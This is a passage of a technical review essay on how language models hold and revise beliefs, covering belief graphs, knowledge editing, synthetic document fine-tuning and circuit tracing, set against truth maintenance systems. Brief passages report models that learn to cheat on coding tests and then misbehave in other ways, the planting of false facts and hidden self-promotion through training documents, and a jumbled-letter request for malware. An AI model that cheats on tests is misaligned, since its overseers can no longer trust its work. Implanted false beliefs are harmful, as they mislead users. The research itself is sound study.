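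Size was a more immediate obstacle to rule extraction. *NN2Rules* (2022) reported that existing methods that worked from a network's internal structure assumed a single layer of units between input and output. Language models have dozens of such layers. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) concluded that rule extraction was very hard to scale to complex input data.

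### Belief graphs built by questioning

Language models made another approach possible because they answer questions in words. A researcher can count a model as believing a statement if it answers "true" or "yes" when asked about it. The researcher then has a unit for each statement without having to find anything inside the network that corresponds to it.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues used this approach to look for dependencies. They trained a model with 125 million parameters to classify claims such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears" as true or false. For each claim, they adjusted the parameters until the model's answer reversed, then checked which of its other answers had changed. In the resulting graph, an arrow runs from each claim whose answer they reversed to every other claim whose answer changed with it.

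For one set of 10,444 claims, this took 25 hours on a graphics processor and produced 1.88 million arrows, about 1.7% of the possible ones. A second set, of 8,642 claims, had 13% of the possible arrows. Every claim in both sets had at least one arrow. In the first set, the most disruptive 5% of reversals each turned at least 211 correct answers into wrong ones. When Hase and colleagues inspected parts of the graph, they saw no reason why some claims were connected and others weren't, and described the pattern as "essentially random".

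They also tested whether the arrows were transitive: if reversing A changes B, and reversing B changes C, reversing A should usually change C too. This happened 66.6% of the time in the first set and 24.4% in the second. In a justification-based system without outlists, retractions are always transitive, because a node that needs B must go out whenever B does.

These results have two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish. The model may have been too small to have any sensible dependencies. Or, because all the answers depend on the same parameters, the adjustments may have disturbed unrelated answers, in which case the arrows partly show side effects of the method.

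The graph meets only one of the three conditions, which is that its units stand for statements. Reversing one claim at a time can't show which claims are jointly sufficient. It also misses alternative support, as did the method Doyle criticised, which recovered reasons from a ranking of beliefs. The graph doesn't control the model either, since erasing an arrow has no effect on the model's answers.

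In the same year, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, left the model unchanged and added a separate memory. They cited de Kleer's assumption-based system as one of their influences. The memory stored the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about 85 animals and plants, along with its confidence in each. People had collected 2,612 constraints from existing databases, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and breaking a constraint carried a penalty. A solver then searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, which included penalties for overruling the model.

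Suppose the model outputs that a poodle is a dog, with a confidence of 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with a confidence of 0.3. Keeping both answers violates the constraint that dogs have tails, which carries a penalty of 0.8. Reversing the first answer carries a penalty of 0.9, and reversing the second carries a penalty of 0.3. The solver therefore reverses the second, so that the poodle has a tail. This resembles McAllester's use of certainties to choose a culprit, except that here the numbers come partly from the model.

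The system also included relevant earlier answers as reminders when asking the model a new question. For example, the model answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the question included a reminder that swallows are not fish. With reminders and the solver together, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 97.0%. Accuracy on 12,525 facts rose from 69.3 to 86.6 on the F1 scale, which runs to 100 and penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods. The accuracy figure overstates the method's performance, because Kassner and colleagues had labelled many of the facts by applying the same constraints to a smaller set they had checked by hand. The solver could also introduce errors. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and enough weak constraints of this kind added up to make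 the solver mark "a rat is a cat" as true.

BeliefBank has an entry for each statement, and these entries control the system's answers, but not those of the model inside it. Each answer is based on the model's own confidence, and the constraints, unlike justifications, only discourage certain combinations of answers. If the solver changes "a poodle is a dog" to false, "a poodle has a tail" will usually stay in the memory, because the model had classified it as true separately. People supplied the constraints, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could obtain them from a model.

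Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model produce the links itself. Their system, REFLEX, builds a new graph for each multiple-choice question:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement.
2. It asks the model for a set of statements that would together imply that answer.
3. It asks the model whether it accepts each of these statements and whether they really do imply the answer.
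4. It asks for reasons for those statements in turn, down to a fixed depth, and adds the negation of each statement.
5. A solver finds the changes that remove contradictions at the lowest cost, then drops any rules that still conflict with the result.

In one example, the model rated as true both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with higher confidence for spiders. Its reasons for the spider claim were that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent. But it also rated as true that spiders do not give live birth. The solver resolved the conflict by rejecting the claim that spiders give live birth, so REFLEX chose the giraffe.

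The graphs had more than 350 nodes per question on average. On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency, measured as in BeliefBank but against the model's own rules, by 8 to 11 percentage points:

| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
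| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Making the model's answers agree with its own rules hardly changed their accuracy. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found that in about 30% of them, the model had failed to produce a rule the answer needed. For example, when asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung instead of the liver because the graph lacked the rule that someone with two lungs can live without one.

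REFLEX came closest to a truth maintenance system, since its links record which statements together imply another. But its published procedure prompts the model for only one set of reasons per statement, so it doesn't collect alternatives systematically. The graph determines the final answer, so in that sense the system's explanation of its choice is accurate. Kassner and colleagues made no claim about how the model reasons internally. Without the graph, the model would go back to its original answers about spiders.

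They suggested keeping the graph from one question to the next and feeding its corrections back into the model. Others later pursued related ideas, giving language-model programs lasting memories with recorded reasons and changing facts in a model's parameters. The models in all three experiments were far smaller than those of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how consistent current models are.

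### Do language models have beliefs?

All three experiments counted an answer as a belief, which some researchers dispute. Hase and colleagues defended the word by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we might as well say a raccoon has beliefs, because any technical substitute would lead us to the same predictions about its behaviour. They treated belief as a matter of degree and measured how far their models qualified. When they reworded a question, the model gave the same answer 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. A model that correctly accepted a statement such as "a viper is a vertebrate" was right about consequences such as "a viper has a brain" 85.6% of the time. But when a model got such a consequence wrong, it rejected the original statement, as logic would require, only 16.5% of the time.

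That last score counts less against the models than it may seem, because a justification-based system doesn't reason backward from a false conclusion to a false premise either, unless the problem solver supplies a separate justification for that inference. Changing answers when a question is reworded is more damaging, because it leaves unclear which answer a node should represent.

Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan argue that a language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts the next item in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many matters because it helps. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text. They consider it an open question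 whether any model does so, and think that answering it requires looking inside the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model represents belief. It should be accurate on plain matters of fact. It should be coherent, so that it respects logic and doesn't change with the wording. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for arithmetic. And the model should use it in producing its output. Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. For example, other researchers had trained probes, small programs that use a model's activations to predict whether it treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein had found that the probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the test included sentences with "not", so the probes had evidently picked up something other than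 truth.

Representations that met these four standards would supply the nodes for a truth maintenance system, and the standard of use would ensure that those nodes affected the output. But none of the standards requires a record of reasons. Coherence requires only that beliefs fit together, as in the coherence theory that Harman defended. A language model could therefore have beliefs in this sense and still be like the people in his argument, who hold many beliefs but can't recall their reasons for them.

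## Changing one fact inside a trained model, 2021–2026

BeliefBank and REFLEX corrected answers outside the model, so the model on its own still produced the old ones. Knowledge editing instead changes the model's parameters to try to change its answers about one fact. Developers want this because facts go out of date, and retraining a large model each time would cost far too much.

An edit replaces an old answer with a new one, so that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain. A retraction may leave no answer, as when the highways office withdrew its report and the fair organiser no longer had a view about the coast road. The tasks are otherwise alike. Beliefs that followed only from the old fact should go, those that follow from the new one should come in, and the rest should stay. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects.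 A truth maintenance system finds them by following justifications, which an editor of a neural network doesn't have.

### Rewriting one entry in a layer

The best-known methods locate a fact in the network and then edit it there. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced one of these, ROME, in 2022. To locate a fact, they run the model on a sentence such as "Lionel Messi plays for" and add random noise to the numbers that represent the name, so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, summarize the usual finding that recall of a fact depends most on the early-to-middle layers, at the last word fragment of the subject's name.

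The editor treats a table of parameters W in one of these layers as a memory. The subject produces a list of numbers k, called the key, and the layer turns it into another list v, the value, which carries what the model has stored about the subject:

Wk = v.

The editor searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Inter Miami", then adds a change Δ to the table so that (W + Δ)k = v*. The simplest such change is

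Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k).

This is a rank-one update, since it multiplies one column of numbers by one row. (ROME's own formula also takes into account which keys are common, to disturb them less.)

The formula shows where else the edit has an effect. The value for any other key k′ changes by

(v* − v) × (k·k′) / (k·k).

If the two keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the other subject receives nine-tenths of the change. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.) The edit therefore spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not anything about them depends on Messi's club. It may also disturb other facts about Messi, because his name produces much the same key when the question is about his mother. And it may not change the answer to which club the captain of Argentina plays for, although it should, because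 that question names a different subject, with a different key.

### Testing the ripple effects

Early tests checked only that the model gave the new answer, that it still did so when the question was reworded, and that facts about other subjects did not change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether other facts that should change as a result of an edit did so. They give its size as 5,000 edits, although the sets they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. To mark the answers, they wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, such as that siblings share a mother, and applied them to the public database Wikidata. This supplied the dependency graph that the models lacked.

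They counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. The table uses their example, in which the musician Prince gains a brother called Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on edits about popular subjects.

| What the question tests | Example | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 22.0% | 57.2% |
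| Combining the edit with facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Reaching the edit from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Other names for the subject | The siblings of Prince under his full name | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same person | 20.6% | 78.0% |

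ROME did worst on questions that start from a subject other than the edited one and on questions about other facts about the edited subject, as the key-value picture would lead one to expect. Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits. Only 20.5% repeated the old answer. In 45% the model avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. So in most failures, the problem wasn't that the edit had stayed too local. The evasive answers loosely resemble a two-pass retraction that stops after the first pass.

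The right-hand column shows results from a much simpler method. Cohen and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Averaged over the three sets, LLaMA scored 82% this way and 53% with ROME. The model can combine a fact in the prompt with others while it produces the answer. But this method doesn't retract the old fact, and the old answer returns without the added sentence, so it is more like switching on an assumption for a single question.

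Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that chain several facts together. For example, after editing a model to name a different British prime minister, they asked who the prime minister is married to. Edited models could usually repeat the new fact but failed most of the chained questions. A program that kept the edits in a separate memory and consulted it at each step did much better.

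Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada M. (2026) still found this gap in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, which tested models with questions generated from logical rules. Models edited with ROME or ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) scored up to 24% lower on entailed facts than on the edited facts.

### Editing as belief revision

These benchmarks assume that someone can say what should follow from an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argued that this is often the difficult part. They treated editing as belief revision and listed twelve open problems, several of which would arise even with full access to the model's reasons.

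One problem with editing a model is that new information may fit several possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Doyle's program faced the same choice whenever it had to decide which assumption to retract after a contradiction. A related problem is that two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs, and few researchers check what a model's starting beliefs are. Edits such as "The Space Needle is in London" also come without a source or evidence, so it's unclear how much weight the model should give them. Finally, many consequences of an edit are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

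Another problem is that the model may imitate the many people who wrote its training text instead of having one set of beliefs, in which case an edit might change the beliefs of only some of the characters it imitates. Nothing in its training has taught it to revise beliefs, either. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and a few more steps of the same training won't necessarily make it revise its beliefs rationally.

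To avoid the disagreement about right answers, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built a dataset for which they could calculate them. They took facts from Wikidata, added dependencies of their own, so that where a person studied made some occupations more likely, and generated 204 million tokens (word fragments) of simple sentences. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on these sentences and gave the same data to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, a program that updates probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. Then they edited facts in the model, such as where someone studied, and compared it with the Bayesian reasoner after giving the reasoner the same new facts.

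The edited model stated the new fact correctly every time. On dependent questions whose answers should also have changed, such as the person's occupation, it matched the ideal reasoner 97% of the time before the edit and 1% afterward. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

The 1% needs careful interpretation because the training sentences also stated people's occupations directly. The model could therefore have learned each occupation as a separate fact, in effect with its own support. The ideal reasoner inferred occupations from places of study because its designers had specified which facts depended on which. The model was also small and had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" meant. The result shows that training on data containing a dependency doesn't guarantee that an edit will follow that dependency, but it is weaker evidence of what a large model would do.

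### What a small update can guarantee

If poor design were the only problem with editing methods, a better method might automatically carry every edit through to its consequences. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) examines whether any network could do this when the update is small.

They give each statement q a score *s*(q), such as the logarithm of the probability that the model completes a sentence with the right word. The gradient φ of the statement lists how fast its score would rise if each parameter increased. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, the score changes by approximately the inner product of the two lists:

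Δ*s*(q) ≈ φ·Δθ.

To calculate this, one multiplies each parameter's change by its gradient entry and adds the results. For example, if a model had two parameters and a statement had the gradient (2, 1), raising the first parameter by 0.1 and leaving the second unchanged would raise the score by 0.2.

When an update raises the score of either a statement or its negation, it should lower the score of the other by the same amount. For this to happen under every possible update, the two gradients must be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1.

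Chang and colleagues measured the similarity between the two sentences' gradients for 410 pairs such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", each completed with "Paris". The average was 0.85 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 0.86 for the 30-billion version and 0.62 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. If the two gradients have equal length and a similarity of 0.85, a small step along the true sentence's gradient raises the negated sentence's score 85% as much as the true sentence's. The researchers measured only the last block of layers and the output layer, which are closest to the choice of word. Part of the similarity may come from both sentences ending in "Paris".

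Negation alone is not an impossible demand. Chang and colleagues show that a network could meet it, along with the demand that "A is B's parent" and "B is A's child" rise together, if its gradients kept the pair of people separate from the relation between them. The impossibility comes from chaining facts. "Messi plays for Inter Miami" and "Inter Miami is in the United States" together give a conclusion about where Messi plays, so the network has to handle "and". The argument runs as follows:

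1. The gradient of "p and q" depends only on the gradients of p and q, through some rule F.
2. F is linear in each input, so reversing the sign of one input reverses the sign of the result.
3. "p and p" means the same as p. If u is the gradient of p, then F(u, u) = u.
4. "Not p" has the gradient −u, and "not p and not p" means the same as "not p", so F(−u, −u) = −u.
5. By step 2, reversing both signs changes nothing, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u.

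Steps 4 and 5 give u = −u, so u must be zero. But if a statement's gradient is zero, no small update can change its score to first order, so this method could not edit it.

The second step is the most questionable. Chang and colleagues derive it from the strong requirement that if a weighted combination of scores stays the same under every small update, it must still do so after every statement in it is joined by "and" to the same further statement. A critic could reject this requirement and so avoid the theorem's conclusion.

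Even if every step of the proof is accepted, the theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers all small updates. An editor might still propagate a change by choosing one of the particular updates that change the related statements correctly, or by taking many steps, during which the gradients change. Chang and colleagues demanded the guarantee because they expect suitable updates to be hard to find when many facts share the same parameters. A truth maintenance system with plain justifications offers such a guarantee.

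### From statements to training documents

A different kind of dependence is easier to define for a neural network: how far an answer depends on a particular document in the training data. The direct test is to train the model again without the document, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. With *n* training documents, leaving out document z changes the score of q by roughly

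(1/*n*) φ·H⁻¹g,

where φ is again the gradient of q, g is the gradient of the model's error on the document, and H describes how the average error curves as the parameters change. Apart from the correction by H, this is the same kind of inner product as before. For large networks the estimate is rough, and it describes a small adjustment to the finished model better than it describes a full retraining.

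In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt. For example, a document that names the child before the parent might hardly affect the model's answer to a question that names the parent first.

Influence functions connect answers to training documents, not to other statements, so they can't supply justifications. They also have trouble with alternative support, because if two documents each suffice to teach a fact, leaving out either one changes little and both may appear unimportant.

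Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model entirely, for privacy or safety, and dependencies between statements then matter again. Suppose they remove the fact that Ana is Ben's grandmother. If the model still contains the facts that Ana is Carl's mother and that Carl is Ben's father, anyone can deduce the removed fact, so the developers have to remove one of those too. Ruihan Wu and colleagues tested several methods for this in 2024, partly on invented family trees. The methods either left enough information to deduce the fact or removed many unrelated facts with it.

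Even with perfect records, choosing the fewest facts to remove would be NP-hard, as it is in a truth maintenance system.

### Training on false documents

In the most thorough method, synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train the target model on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false statement as true, instead of changing one entry. A language model writes these documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a carefully chosen prompt and with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, using 24 false facts and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

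One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it had spread, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Both the prompt and the documents influenced answers to such indirect questions. AlphaEdit mostly didn't, even though the researchers had split the false story into separate claims and edited each one into the model.

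The prompt lost much of its effect when the researchers challenged the model or told it to reason from first principles. Beliefs from the documents usually survived, even through a debate with another model, except when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

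Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give another reason not to treat following a prompt as belief. When an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. They also found words such as "false" and "wrong" when they read its activations. The success of "Imagine that" in RippleEdits is therefore evidence that models can reason from a supposition, which is different from revising a belief.

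The documents spread a change more widely partly because they already stated many of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact was true, including supporting background and possible implications. The language model that wrote the documents could add more. The training data therefore described much of the missing dependency graph, and the experiment doesn't show how many consequences the trained model would have inferred from the fact alone.

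The method also changes beliefs unrelated to the documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on documents describing invented behaviours, such as a hidden habit of self-promotion, and then asked whether various people and companies were real. The original 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, while the trained models averaged 53%. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. They reduced it by training an earlier version of the model, from before its chat training, and adding the resulting parameter changes to the finished model. The figures fell to 18% and 25%, still well above those of the original model.

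Adding a belief also seems easier than removing an old connection. Models that learn to cheat also start to misbehave in other ways. To try to break this link, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on documents that presented cheating on coding tests as acceptable. The model came to describe cheating favourably, but when it later learned to cheat, it still misbehaved in other ways. Documents that created a new connection, between cheating and certain ethical opinions, did affect later training as intended.

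### Knowing what should change and making it change

An edit can fail because nobody has worked out which other facts should change, or because the parameters don't change as intended. Most of the experiments above don't separate these two causes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing so in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They tested ten editing methods on 839 edits from RippleEdits, and gave every method a list of related facts to change and nearby facts to keep. The table shows results for three of the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. JNO, Huang and colleagues' own method, plans all the changes together and declines edits that it predicts will fail.

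| What the score measures | ROME | SAKE | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 96.3% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Consequences by logical rules | 53.8% | 62.5% | 72.1% |
| Reasoning that combines the edit with other facts | 37.3% | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Keeping other facts about the subject | 36.1% | 58.7% | 72.4% |

Even with the lists, the best method got more than a quarter of the logical consequences wrong and lost more than a quarter of the facts it should have kept. Incorrect entries explain little of this, since an audit found that about 95% of the entries to change and 97% of the entries to keep were correct. But the audit didn't count relevant facts missing from the lists, and these omissions may have caused some of the failures.

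The remaining difficulty arises because facts share parameters. Suppose an editor knows that a statement's score should rise by 1 and its negation's should fall by 1. If their gradients were equal in length and exactly opposite, the smallest update that raised the first score by 1 would also lower the second by 1. If the gradients instead had a cosine similarity of 0.85, an update could still make both changes, but it would have to be about 3.7 times as large. Larger updates disturb more of the other facts and make the inner-product formula less reliable. Chang and colleagues found that the formula predicted real changes in a Qwen3 model well up to a step size of 0.01 and badly at 0.1.

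Huang and colleagues derive a similar limit for the keys in a layer. If an edit must leave another fact's value unchanged, and the two facts' keys have a similarity of *d*, the largest change the editor can make is √(1 − *d*²) times what it would be if the keys were unrelated. At a similarity of 0.9, this is 44%.

Nothing like this happens in a truth maintenance system, which stores each node's status separately. The claim that getting the graph is the hard part therefore needs qualifying for parameter edits. Even with a complete list of the consequences it should have, making the change would still be much harder than it was for Doyle's program.

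## Tracing dependencies inside a network's computation, 2020–2026

The lists of consequences used to test knowledge editing came from databases and hand-written rules. Other researchers have tried to recover dependencies from the network itself by tracing how its activations affect one another while it produces an answer. If this worked well enough, a program could store the results as justifications without anyone having to write them by hand.

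### Replacing a value to see what changes

The basic tool is intervention. A researcher runs the network on a prompt, replaces one internal value, and lets the computation continue. If the output changes, it depended on that value. ROME locates facts with one version of this procedure, which adds noise and restores activations. Other versions set the value to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a different prompt, and these choices can identify different parts of the same network.

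Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layers. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and each contains several heads that independently select which positions to copy from. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues used interventions to study how a small transformer, GPT-2 Small, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together account for most of this behaviour. Some detect that John appears twice, others keep that name from being copied, and heads called name movers copy the name that remains. A circuit is a part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*,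 automated the search for circuits with a program that removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the model's output. On the same task, every head it kept belonged to the circuit that Wang's group had found by hand.

These circuits describe procedures. A name mover copies whichever name is left, so it doesn't stand for a statement such as "Mary got the drink". Researchers had to look at smaller parts to find anything like a node for a statement.

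### Superposition

The smallest obvious part of a network is the neuron, a unit in an MLP layer whose activation is one number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept is a different direction:

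- concept 1: (1, 0)
- concept 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can test for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. If only concept 2 is present, its test gives about 1, and the other two give about −0.5. Replacing negative results with zero leaves only concept 2. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, their tests give 0.5 each, and the test for concept 3 is negative. But if all three are present, they cancel out and every test gives zero. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case in text.

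Neither neuron stands for a concept here. The first neuron's activation changes with all three, so setting it to zero would disturb all three.

To separate the concepts, researchers train an additional network that expresses the activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Each feature is inactive on most text. Earlier features combined so many neurons that circuits built from them became too large to analyze. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, instead replaces an MLP layer with a form of this network called a transcoder.

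Researchers have not settled whether circuits need such features. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as small as circuits made of learned features. Even with a small circuit of neurons, someone still has to work out what each neuron contributes.

### Circuit tracing

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers on a method called circuit tracing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explained the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. It has six steps:

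1. Train a replacement model. A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each position in the text.
2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers add error terms, which make up the exact difference between the transcoder's outputs and the original ones. They also hold the attention patterns, meaning the choices of which positions to copy from, at their values in the original run.
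3. Calculate the edges between features. With the attention patterns fixed, each active feature has a simple linear effect on the input of later features.
4. Prune the graph. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.
5. Label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles.
6. Test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

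The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a* is the activation of the source and *w* is its linear effect on the target. If a feature has an activation of 2 and an effect of 0.3, its edge has a weight of 0.6. The weights of all the edges coming into a feature add up to its total input, which has to pass a threshold for the feature to become active.

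The second step is needed because the replacement alone only roughly matches the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word fragment as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. With the error terms added, the outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt, but the replacement may still compute them differently.

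### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph contained both a route that relied on a memorized answer and a longer one in which the model first found the state and then its capital. On the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated a group of features that the researchers labelled "say a capital", and this group and the Texas group both activated "say Austin".

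The researchers then tested the graph in Haiku itself. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values, a stronger change than switching them off. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas.

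In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they substituted places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

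This is close to what a retraction should do. The researchers changed one intermediate result, and the model produced the right consequence without being given it. Knowledge editors had done badly at such two-step questions. But the swap lasts for only one run of the model, and it doesn't withdraw the fact that Dallas is in Texas. A truth maintenance system would have a node for that fact. In the attribution graph, the fact corresponds to the edge from Dallas to Texas, which depends on parameters that many other facts share. Inhibiting the Texas features blocks Texas altogether, including on prompts that mention Houston or the Alamo.

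The two-step route also appears in questions about places other than Dallas. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 100 questions of this form. Half had a US state as the middle step and half had a country. Their automatic method found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the features were present but the method missed them. Suppressing the middle step generally made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely, even on questions the model had originally got wrong.

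### Attribution graphs and justification graphs

Both kinds of graph have nodes and arrows, but they record different things:

| | Justification graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| A node is | a statement | a feature active at one position in the text |
| A link records | that a set of nodes together suffices for another | how much one node added to another's input |
| Alternative reasons are | separate justifications | terms in the same sum |
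| It applies | until someone changes the record | to one output on one prompt |
| It leaves out | whatever the problem solver didn't report | what lies behind the error terms and attention patterns, and inactive features |
| Circular support is | possible, so the system has to exclude it | impossible, since edges only run from earlier layers to later ones |

The weights don't directly show which sets of reasons are enough for a feature to reach its threshold. As with the unit that had 100 inputs, there may be far too many such sets to list, and removing one source may also change the others. *Query Circuits* (2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in methods that score each connection by its separate effect. These scores ignore the combined effects of connections, and accounting for those fully is NP-hard.

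Holding attention fixed can remove the most important step from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Haiku answers with "B", the letter for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it omits how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The researchers write that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

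Error terms can also hide the explanation for a model's output. When someone used a mixture of capitals and jumbled letters to ask Haiku for malicious software, the model refused. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes at the jumbled words were error terms.

Because the graphs show only active features, they omit the kind of dependency that Doyle recorded in outlists. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "can't answer the question" are active by default when Haiku acts as an assistant, and that features for familiar names suppress them. In Doyle's terms, "can't answer" has "this name is familiar" on its outlist. When the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the answer depends partly on "can't answer" being out, but the graph doesn't show this. The researchers found the connection by comparing prompts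 about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the computation their graphs capture. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, features and input words accounted for 80% of the inputs to the most important nodes. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest started from error terms. The strength of a connection between two features correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse after many layers.

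Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had explained only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They published successful cases, which they say are a biased sample. A truth maintenance system with justifications for only a quarter of its beliefs would leave most retractions unfinished.

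### Backup pathways

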